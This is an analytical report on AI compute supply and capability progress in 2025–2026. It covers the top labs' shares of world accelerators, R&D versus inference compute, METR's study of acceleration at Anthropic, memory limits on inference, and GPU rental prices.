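Many accelerators never go to a frontier lab. Google and Meta use many of them to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and Google devotes about half its machine-learning compute to cloud customers. Smaller AI developers and companies running freely available models use others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-resourced labs were using in December 2025. The last column compares these estimates with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

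| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

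Epoch AI concluded in May that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute. That conclusion depends on how long chips take to install. The 16 million figure is based on chips starting to run one quarter after they are sold. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were running at the end of 2025, and the five labs' share was 51%. CoreWeave's faster installations point to the lower share, but sales to server makers point to the higher one. Hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips could raise the labs' share by up to five percentage points.

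Labs can grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9. With better chips, that means growth from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. If both rates continue, a lab's share changes as follows:

share after *t* years = present share × (lab's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^*t*

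If the labs' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's stock grows threefold, the labs' share grows by a third each year. Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had roughly 20% at the end of 2025. They would reach 40% in about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. The table shows how long the share would take to reach 100%, for those two labs and for all five, including a case where the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of quarterly sales.

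| Labs and starting share | World grows threefold | World grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years |
| All five, 38% | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| All five, 51% | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

Given the assumed growth rates, these are upper limits, because other users won't give up every chip. But only OpenAI has disclosed enough to measure its growth, and the other labs may be growing more slowly. OpenAI itself expects to slow down. If the "low double-digit" number of gigawatts it forecasts for 2027 means 12, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

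A lab can partly escape a slowdown in chip sales by outbidding other users, but once it can't increase its share of the world's compute any further, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It doesn't expect progress to stop if spending falls short, since labs would still receive better chips and could train new models on the ones they had. Chip sales should predict the labs' compute better as their share rises, because they will have less room to grow by outbidding others.

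### Experiments, final runs and inference

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development, which covers experiments and the final training runs for released models. In 2024, research and development took a larger share.

Final runs use a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public. They estimated the cost of each released model's final run as:

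cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They then divided the total by what the company had spent on research compute, matching spending to models released a quarter later. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went mainly to experiments, unreleased models and the generation of training data. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Excluding that model lowers the share to about 12%.

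Final training runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because labs work hard to keep chips busy during a final run, whereas chips often sit idle between experiments or while engineers fix a failed job.

If OpenAI had still devoted about 10% of its research compute to final runs in 2025, those runs would have used about 5% of its total compute. A small change in that share can outweigh a large delivery of chips. Suppose a lab's total compute grows fourfold in a year. Compute for final runs also grows fourfold if their share stays at 5%, but it only doubles if the share falls to 2.5%, and it grows eightfold if the share rises to 10%. Chip sales would look the same in all three cases.

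Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year, even though its total compute kept growing. Historically, each whole-numbered GPT generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the last. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI had more compute to spare for a later, larger run, so the chips delivered in 2025 may affect the size of training runs well after the usual delay.

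Anthropic divided its compute differently from OpenAI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, at most 7% to free public access, and at least 66% to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its model Claude. A year earlier, the share for serving paying customers was at most 44%.

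Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over that year, so one might have expected serving to take a larger share. The company says it had too little compute to meet demand, and it treats its chips as one pool for all purposes. It also schedules training around customers' busiest hours, according to a source cited in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). The same accelerator can therefore serve customers in the afternoon and train a model at night, so any fixed split between training and inference chips is unreliable.

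### When demand moves

Forecasters often mistake news about a single large buyer for news about total demand. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled data-centre leases in the United States, and many investors took this as a sign that Microsoft had ordered too much capacity. But Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that fiscal year. In March TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped more projects, but that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity.

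Despite the cancellations, hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and by October Microsoft's own Atlanta site was the largest AI data centre in the world. A company may cancel a lease because it has found a better site, or because a customer has moved to another cloud. Cancellations would be stronger evidence of weak demand if several large buyers cancelled at once and nobody else took the space.

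In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which moved a large amount of compute between labs without any new chips. Musk said SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using in December.

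Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits on the day it announced the deal, and expected full access to the site within the month. A new order to Nvidia would have taken much longer to add capacity. The deal did not change the world's supply of compute, but it moved chips that xAI had installed to train Grok over to serving Claude. Someone tracking only shipments would have missed this change, although it affected both companies' plans.

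The arrangement can also end quickly. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), listed a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and a right for either side to leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's later filing describes a larger deal with initial periods that end in January and March 2027, after which the 90-day notice term applies. Most of Anthropic's other contracts are firmer, and those with Amazon and Google require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. In a downturn, Anthropic would therefore probably give up SpaceXAI's Nvidia chips before Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

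Investors became much more worried about such commitments in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) described weeks of concern in October over high valuations and heavy spending. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US share index, fell 5.5%, and Reuters linked the fall to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending.

Slowing growth at Anthropic gave some reason for concern about demand. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150% to 45%. Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth about $800 billion by Tom's Hardware's count, and needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them. Axios reported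 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much compute.

Hardware orders had not visibly fallen by early December. On 17 November, Nvidia still forecast higher revenue, and Nomura raised its forecast for 2027 rack shipments later that month. Both forecasts are weak evidence about the effect of the sell-off, because customers had placed many of the underlying orders before it. Nvidia's $390 billion figure for purchase commitments is from the end of October, so the next figure, for the end of January, will be more informative.

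Falling share prices can reduce labs' compute by making it harder to raise money for new orders, but only after a delay. Anthropic says it bought its recent capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. At that lead time, a lab that cut its new orders in November 2026 would have less compute than planned from late 2027 or the first half of 2028. Training and release would take about five more months, so the first affected models would appear between spring and autumn 2028.

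## Testing compute supply against capability progress

The computing power that chip designers sell each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. If chip supply drives capability, models should have improved more slowly once the effects of this slowdown reached the labs.

### Supply growth and capability growth since 2023

The test needs a rule for turning growth in supply into growth in scores. A simple one is that each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The yearly rise in ECI should then follow the logarithm of supply growth:

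log 2.5 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.51

By this rule, the slowdown should have roughly halved the yearly rise. A model appears about 7 to 18 months after the chips used to train it ship, so the table shows results for both ends of that range. The last column covers the ten months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which come after the slowdown with either delay.

| Delay | Releases affected by chips sold in 2023 | ECI growth around that time | Expected growth after the slowdown | Actual growth |
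|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | August 2023 to July 2024 | About 3 points a year | About 1.5 points a year | 15 points a year |
| 18 months | July 2024 to June 2025 | About 14 points a year | About 7 points a year | 15 points a year |

Capability did not slow down under either assumption. Even assuming the longer delay, we would expect Fable 5 to score only about 156, but Epoch AI gives it 162.5, a difference of about twice the usual error in a frontier model's score.

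METR's time horizon supports the same answer, but less precisely. It rose from 19 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, doubling about every 3.8 months. If growth had then slowed to half that speed, the time horizon would have reached about 4 hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for that model is about 12 hours, with an interval that Understanding AI reports as 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean that growth slowed after GPT-5, and the high end that the time horizon doubled about every five weeks.

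Faster growth in compute supply preceded faster AI progress once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI frontier to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Both dates follow the 2023 chip surge by a plausible lag. But supply growth then fell without a slowdown in progress, and Anthropic's models began improving even faster around October 2025. Chip shipments were already growing at the lower rate 7 to 18 months before that, between April 2024 and March 2025.

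The labs avoided much of the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, so growth in their own computing power is a better measure of their resources than growth in world supply. But their computing power grew fairly steadily, so it doesn't explain why capability growth changed.

### How few observations there are

The period from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 has 15 quarters. With an 18-month delay, only nine quarters of supply can be paired with a later quarter of capability. Each pair is also noisy, because the frontier rises about 3.5 points a quarter and measurement error can be as large as that. If each score is uncertain by three points, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about four (√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2), so a quarter with no progress could look much like one with twice the normal amount.

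The larger problem is that supply growth clearly changed pace only once, so the nine noisy pairs contain about one independent observation of what happens after chip supply slows. An analyst who is free to choose any delay between 7 and 18 months can also match that one change to a turning point in capability anywhere within a window of almost a year. Analysts should therefore fix the delay before looking at the scores.

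On the forum LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The two labs depend on the same few memory makers and the same packaging company, so world supply is a poor explanation for changes a year apart. Each lab's own purchases or training methods could explain the timing.

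### Reasoning models and the first acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several explanations of the 2024 acceleration by how well they predicted later models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It measured each curve's error on later releases, then added one more release to the early data and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

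They did this for the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

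WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at a problem and no outside tools, whereas recent training has aimed at different conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can use such answers in reinforcement learning, so progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

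Pretraining loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 support the view that the first acceleration came from a change of method. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text kept out of its training data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports it as log-perplexity, with values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.91, or about 40%.

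Anthropic's chief science officer replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which compared pretraining loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The numbers in the table come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
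| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 scored 15 to 22 points above GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored lower than both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. The AECI rose from 130 to 133 to 140 across Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, whose pretraining loss was nearly identical.

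In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Part of that apparent standstill could be measurement error, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens. The change doesn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which came after it.

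These figures are strong evidence against the forecast that more chips will lead to larger pretraining runs and therefore better models. They are weaker evidence against a general link between compute and progress, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had used about ten times as much training compute for reinforcement learning as it had for o1, and had seen clear gains as a result.

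Developers could make increases like that because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of total training compute. If it takes up 1% of a training run, multiplying it by ten makes the whole run only 9% larger. A second tenfold increase brings the run to about twice its original size, and a third brings it to 11 times. The first increase needs hardly any new chips, while the third needs a much bigger cluster or a much longer run.

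*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the time horizon's recent growth of about tenfold a year, predicts that this growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suspects that the share is already too high to double again. If so, chip supply could predict capability better from now on than it did in 2024, when labs could still improve their models with little extra compute.

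### METR's study inside Anthropic

The second acceleration is easier to examine because METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff looked at benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and measures of research efficiency, and conducted about 15 interviews. They published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

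METR estimates that the AECI of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay reads METR's chart as showing an increase from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the change. It thinks Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%.

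METR had not expected a marked acceleration. In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that AI research has diminishing returns and relies on growing compute, so a large speed-up without faster compute growth would require a remarkable increase in something else. Its staff now believe this has probably happened, though they still disagree among themselves.

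METR found that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up, but it did not find that this growth had stopped. Compute could therefore have contributed as much to the AECI each year as before, with the extra 14 points a year coming from other sources.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to an industry-wide forecast. METR suggests it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

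Dprkay used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. One version jumps suddenly at Mythos, a larger class of Claude model that Anthropic introduced in the spring of 2026, and then rises at 1.63 times the earlier slope. It fits the points about as well as METR's single change of slope does. The difference matters for a chip forecast because a jump could come from one unusually large training run, whereas a steeper slope needs a continuing cause.

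Nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one OpenAI had in 2024, delayed because Anthropic was later to use large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. METR partly agrees, saying that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. Neither explanation depends on faster chip deliveries.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw the figures for training compute, so its conclusion about training compute carries some weight, but readers have to take it on trust.

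Benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than its benchmark results imply. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's models complete with 80% reliability inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. If Naam is right, the mismatch between steady compute growth and accelerating capability is smaller than the AECI suggests.

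### Training runs below 10^26 operations

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the same and added that many of the models used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

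Outsiders had expected frontier models to use more training compute. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Any 2026 model that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations therefore outperformed Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its estimated training compute.

A run of this size also needs few chips by current standards. At 40% of peak speed, 29,000 H100s could finish 10^26 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Such a run would have occupied about 2.4% of them, so a delayed shipment would hardly have prevented it.

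However, the statement covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that it is consistent with Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 operations. Fable 5 set the ECI frontier in June 2026, so the exceptions could be the models that matter most for the comparison with chip supply.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in Claude's capabilities to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that yield more capability from the same compute. In the paper that introduced the ECI, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given score to about a sixth each year.

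The two growth rates can be combined. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress is worth another sixfold, the result is the same as 30 times more compute with unchanged methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies a little under half of that:

log 5 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.47

The sixfold estimate is rough and averages over very different kinds of improvement. Reinforcement learning added many points in a short time, and there may not be another change as large. The share due to compute would be smaller than 47% for a lab like Anthropic, whose training compute has apparently stayed below the industry trend for most models.

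### Evidence that more compute improves models

The best evidence for a link comes from controlled experiments, which avoid the problem of two series rising together. In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and their colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes with the same basic method. They found that loss fell smoothly as compute increased, roughly in proportion to:

compute^−0.05

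Ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Relationships like this, called scaling laws, show that more compute improves prediction when everything else stays the same, but they don't establish when the improvement will come or how many ECI points it is worth.

Pretraining loss has also started to matter more again. It has improved quickly in OpenAI's models since GPT-5.3, and the newest have losses below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems one after another. In a footnote, he attributes the sharp improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

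That is the clearest statement from a lab that hardware contributed to a recent acceleration. It doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of research, and the word "long-term" makes it hard to connect the improvement to any particular quarter of chip sales. Mowshowitz also questions how much of the mathematical success came from the lower loss, when so many other things improved at the same time.

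Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, without a significant speed-up from AI assistance. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Here too, the company gave no way to separate their effects.

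Mythos might be another case. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, converts its lead over Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. The analysis includes a guess that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations to train Mythos, which would be in line with Epoch AI's trend for the largest runs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that an unusually large rise in training compute may explain the jump.

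This appears to conflict with METR's conclusion, but dprkay describes how both could be true. Mythos may have used as much compute as Anthropic's longer trend implied, while the Opus models released around it used much less. More compute would then explain part of Mythos's lead, even though overall training compute was not growing faster. A run of 10^27 operations would have taken about a quarter of Anthropic's December 2025 compute for 100 days, so a delivery problem could have delayed it.

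### What a compute slowdown would do

The strongest argument for a link between compute supply and capability progress is that algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and many improvements work only at large scale, so small trials miss them. If labs find fewer improvements when compute grows more slowly, a chip shortage slows capability progress both by limiting the compute available to train models and by slowing algorithmic progress.

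*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, models how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon of AI models. Training compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper assumes that spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, and that algorithmic progress cannot keep accelerating by itself. Under these assumptions, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the time horizon's. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, the paper finds that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend implies.

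The size of that delay depends largely on the assumptions. When two series have both grown at constant rates, the data can't show whether one would slow if the other did. The table shows how much this matters, using an ECI rise of 14 points a year and the fivefold and sixfold rates above. In the middle column, algorithmic progress continues at sixfold a year regardless of compute, and in the last column it slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth.

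| Yearly growth in training compute | ECI rise if algorithmic progress continues | ECI rise if it slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 14 points | 14 points |
| 2.5-fold | 11 points | 8 points |
| None | 7 points | 0 points |

A fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth would reduce capability gains by 3 to 6 points a year. Two or three years of data could distinguish those outcomes if nothing else changed. No frontier lab is known to have gone through such a slowdown.

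METR's results count against strict proportionality. The AECI rose almost twice as fast as before while the growth of training compute did not speed up, which the model by Whitfill and colleagues would not have predicted. METR's explanation is that AI now does part of the research, which the model assumes does not happen. But METR's statement covers only training compute, and Anthropic may have had much more compute for experiments and for running AI agents.

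### Compute for experiments and AI researchers

Denain and Wu found that most of a lab's research compute goes to work outside the final training runs. The quality of a model trained with less than 10^26 operations can therefore depend on far more compute than that figure includes. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in the same article that attributes most of the progress to algorithms.

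How much this matters depends on whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. An invented formula illustrates the disagreement:

research output = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If AI agents quadruple labour and experiment compute stays the same, output doubles. Doubling it again by adding labour alone would take another fourfold increase. If every idea instead required a fixed amount of compute, the first increase in labour would not have raised output. But agents that choose experiments better could get the same knowledge from fewer of them.

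Pachocki accepts that deep-learning research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but expects AI to find simple ideas that people have missed for years. He thinks a burst of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Such ideas would still need testing, though each test might bring a larger improvement.

AI labour also runs on accelerators, so a lab that uses it still depends on chip supply. Dprkay cites OpenAI data in which spending on AI by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. Dprkay supposes that this figure reflects the price to outside customers and that OpenAI's real cost is about a tenth of it. That would be about $270,000 a year for each such researcher, and three more doublings would take it above $2 million. If AI assistance is now the main source of faster progress, a lab needs a growing supply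 of chips to keep increasing that assistance.

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no evidence that algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would become a significant bottleneck in the following 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available on the argument, and it suggests that a hardware shortage is unlikely to stop Anthropic's progress before late 2027.

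METR has little confidence in this finding. Its view of the different bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The finding covers a 12-month window, and Anthropic says it bought its recent capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the absence of a bottleneck may partly mean that the necessary chips were already on order. A lab without a bottleneck might still improve faster with more compute.

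The ECI arithmetic gives a rough sense of how much ordinary supply news could matter. Suppose a lab receives a fifth less computing power than planned and cuts its training compute by the same proportion. Its next model would lose about 0.9 ECI points if algorithmic progress continues unchanged, or about 1.9 points if algorithmic progress slows in proportion. At the recent rate of improvement, that is three to seven weeks of progress.

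Neither loss would be visible in a single score with an error of three points. For the effect to exceed that error, the lab's compute would have to fall short by about 30% if the shortfall also slows algorithmic progress, or by about half if it doesn't. News of shortfalls that large is rare, and a lab can often replace some of the missing chips.

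## Predicting deployment: serving capacity, prices and rationing

A lab that receives a fifth less computing power than planned might fall a few weeks behind in capability, which few outsiders would notice, but if it runs short of chips for serving customers, they notice the same day. Every chatbot answer and every step of an agent's work uses accelerators while the customer waits, and a developer can't prepare most answers in advance. When requests exceed capacity, the developer has to raise prices, limit usage, slow the service or postpone new products.

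Deployment also follows hardware more quickly than capability does. A chip can serve customers as soon as it is running, whereas a model trained on it would appear four to six months later. If installation takes one or two quarters, accelerator sales should affect serving capacity within about six months. Hardware announcements should therefore predict serving capacity better than they predict capability. They predict usage only if customers want more than the existing chips can provide.

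### Why memory limits text generation

A language model answers in two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) treats separately. The model first processes the whole prompt at once and stores the results to avoid recomputing them. It then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the stored context from HBM. They do little arithmetic on each byte they read, so the processor often waits for the memory.

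Memory speed matters less in training, because the model processes many tokens of known text together and each reading of the weights supports far more arithmetic. When memory is the limit, the speed of text generation is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read each second. A rack serving many users at once reads the weights once for all of them, but reads each user's context separately:

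bytes read per token = weights ÷ number of users + stored context per user

Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 GB200s. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes a second. A user with about 8,500 tokens of context needs 0.28 gigabytes of storage. The last row of the table extends the example to users with about 128,000 tokens of context already in memory.

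| Users served at once | Stored context per user | Gigabytes read per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 GB | 5.28 | 109,000 |
| 800 | 0.28 GB | 0.90 | 638,000 |
| 800 | 4.2 GB | 4.8 | 119,000 |

Serving more users at once raises output almost sixfold because each read of the weights serves all of them. Longer contexts cancel most of that gain because each user's stored text has to be read separately. In the short-context case, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users because the rack also has to process all their prompts.

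These are theoretical maximums. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs and found that the hardware reached only about 30% of its peak bandwidth and 65% of its peak arithmetic speed.

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, but its larger and faster HBM alone can raise throughput to as much as 1.9 times the H100's, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. A forecast in H100-equivalents would leave out this entire improvement.

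Memory can also run out of space. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that agents can leave both the processor and the memory's bandwidth underused because the memory has no room for more users' contexts. SemiAnalysis describes how operators then move some of the stored context to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, so a shortage of ordinary memory can also restrict AI services.

### The Inference Performance Index

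*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. According to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each modeled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. This workload depends heavily on memory because the chips must read a great deal of stored text to process a little new text.

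Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the agent capacity but 50% of the computing power, so they could serve about 2.7 times as many agent requests per unit of computing power as the other chips.

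The index counts one GB300 as eight H200s, although a GB300 has only about two and a half times the 8-bit speed of an H200. A forecaster who knows how many GB300s will replace H200s can therefore expect serving capacity to grow much more than the number of H100-equivalents.

That advantage is about to shrink, because one of Nvidia's Rubin chips can serve only about 2.2 times as many agents as a GB300. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the total can't keep growing 4.6-fold unless sales speed up. Rubin delays still matter, because the 390,000 Rubin chips that Nomura removed from its 2026 forecast could serve as many agents as about 860,000 GB300s. For comparison, Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025.

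The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI tested it with another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If software for Blackwell is less mature than software for older chips, real capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

### Rental prices in 2026

Many developers rent accelerators by the hour from cloud companies, so rents directly measure scarcity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. It found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% between January and May, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

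Rents rose further after that. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and data from Ornn, reports that by October the H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, the B200 120% more and the H100 35% more. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same firm and data but gives 143%, 111% and 54%. The Russian article may have confused two comparisons, because Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the top of a different range, which compares rents with what the chips would cost after normal depreciation.

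Measures of rental prices disagree about direction as well as size. Ornn's data show H100 and B200 rents falling during the first quarter to about 23% below their January level, while SemiAnalysis found contract prices rising. Contracts of several months or more make up most of the rental market by value, and SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive to tightening supply. Prices for on-demand rental, which customers can stop at any time, are less informative because providers change them only occasionally. In that market, the share of chips in use shows changes in demand sooner than prices do.

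In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This 29% gap is about as large as the increase Epoch AI reported for the early part of the year, so anyone tracking rental prices should use one series throughout.

SemiAnalysis reports that before late 2025, most of the market expected H100 rents to fall considerably as Blackwell chips made computing power cheaper. Rents rose instead, even though Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers. A forecaster who relied on shipment dates alone would have wrongly predicted a fall.

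### Usage limits and delayed launches

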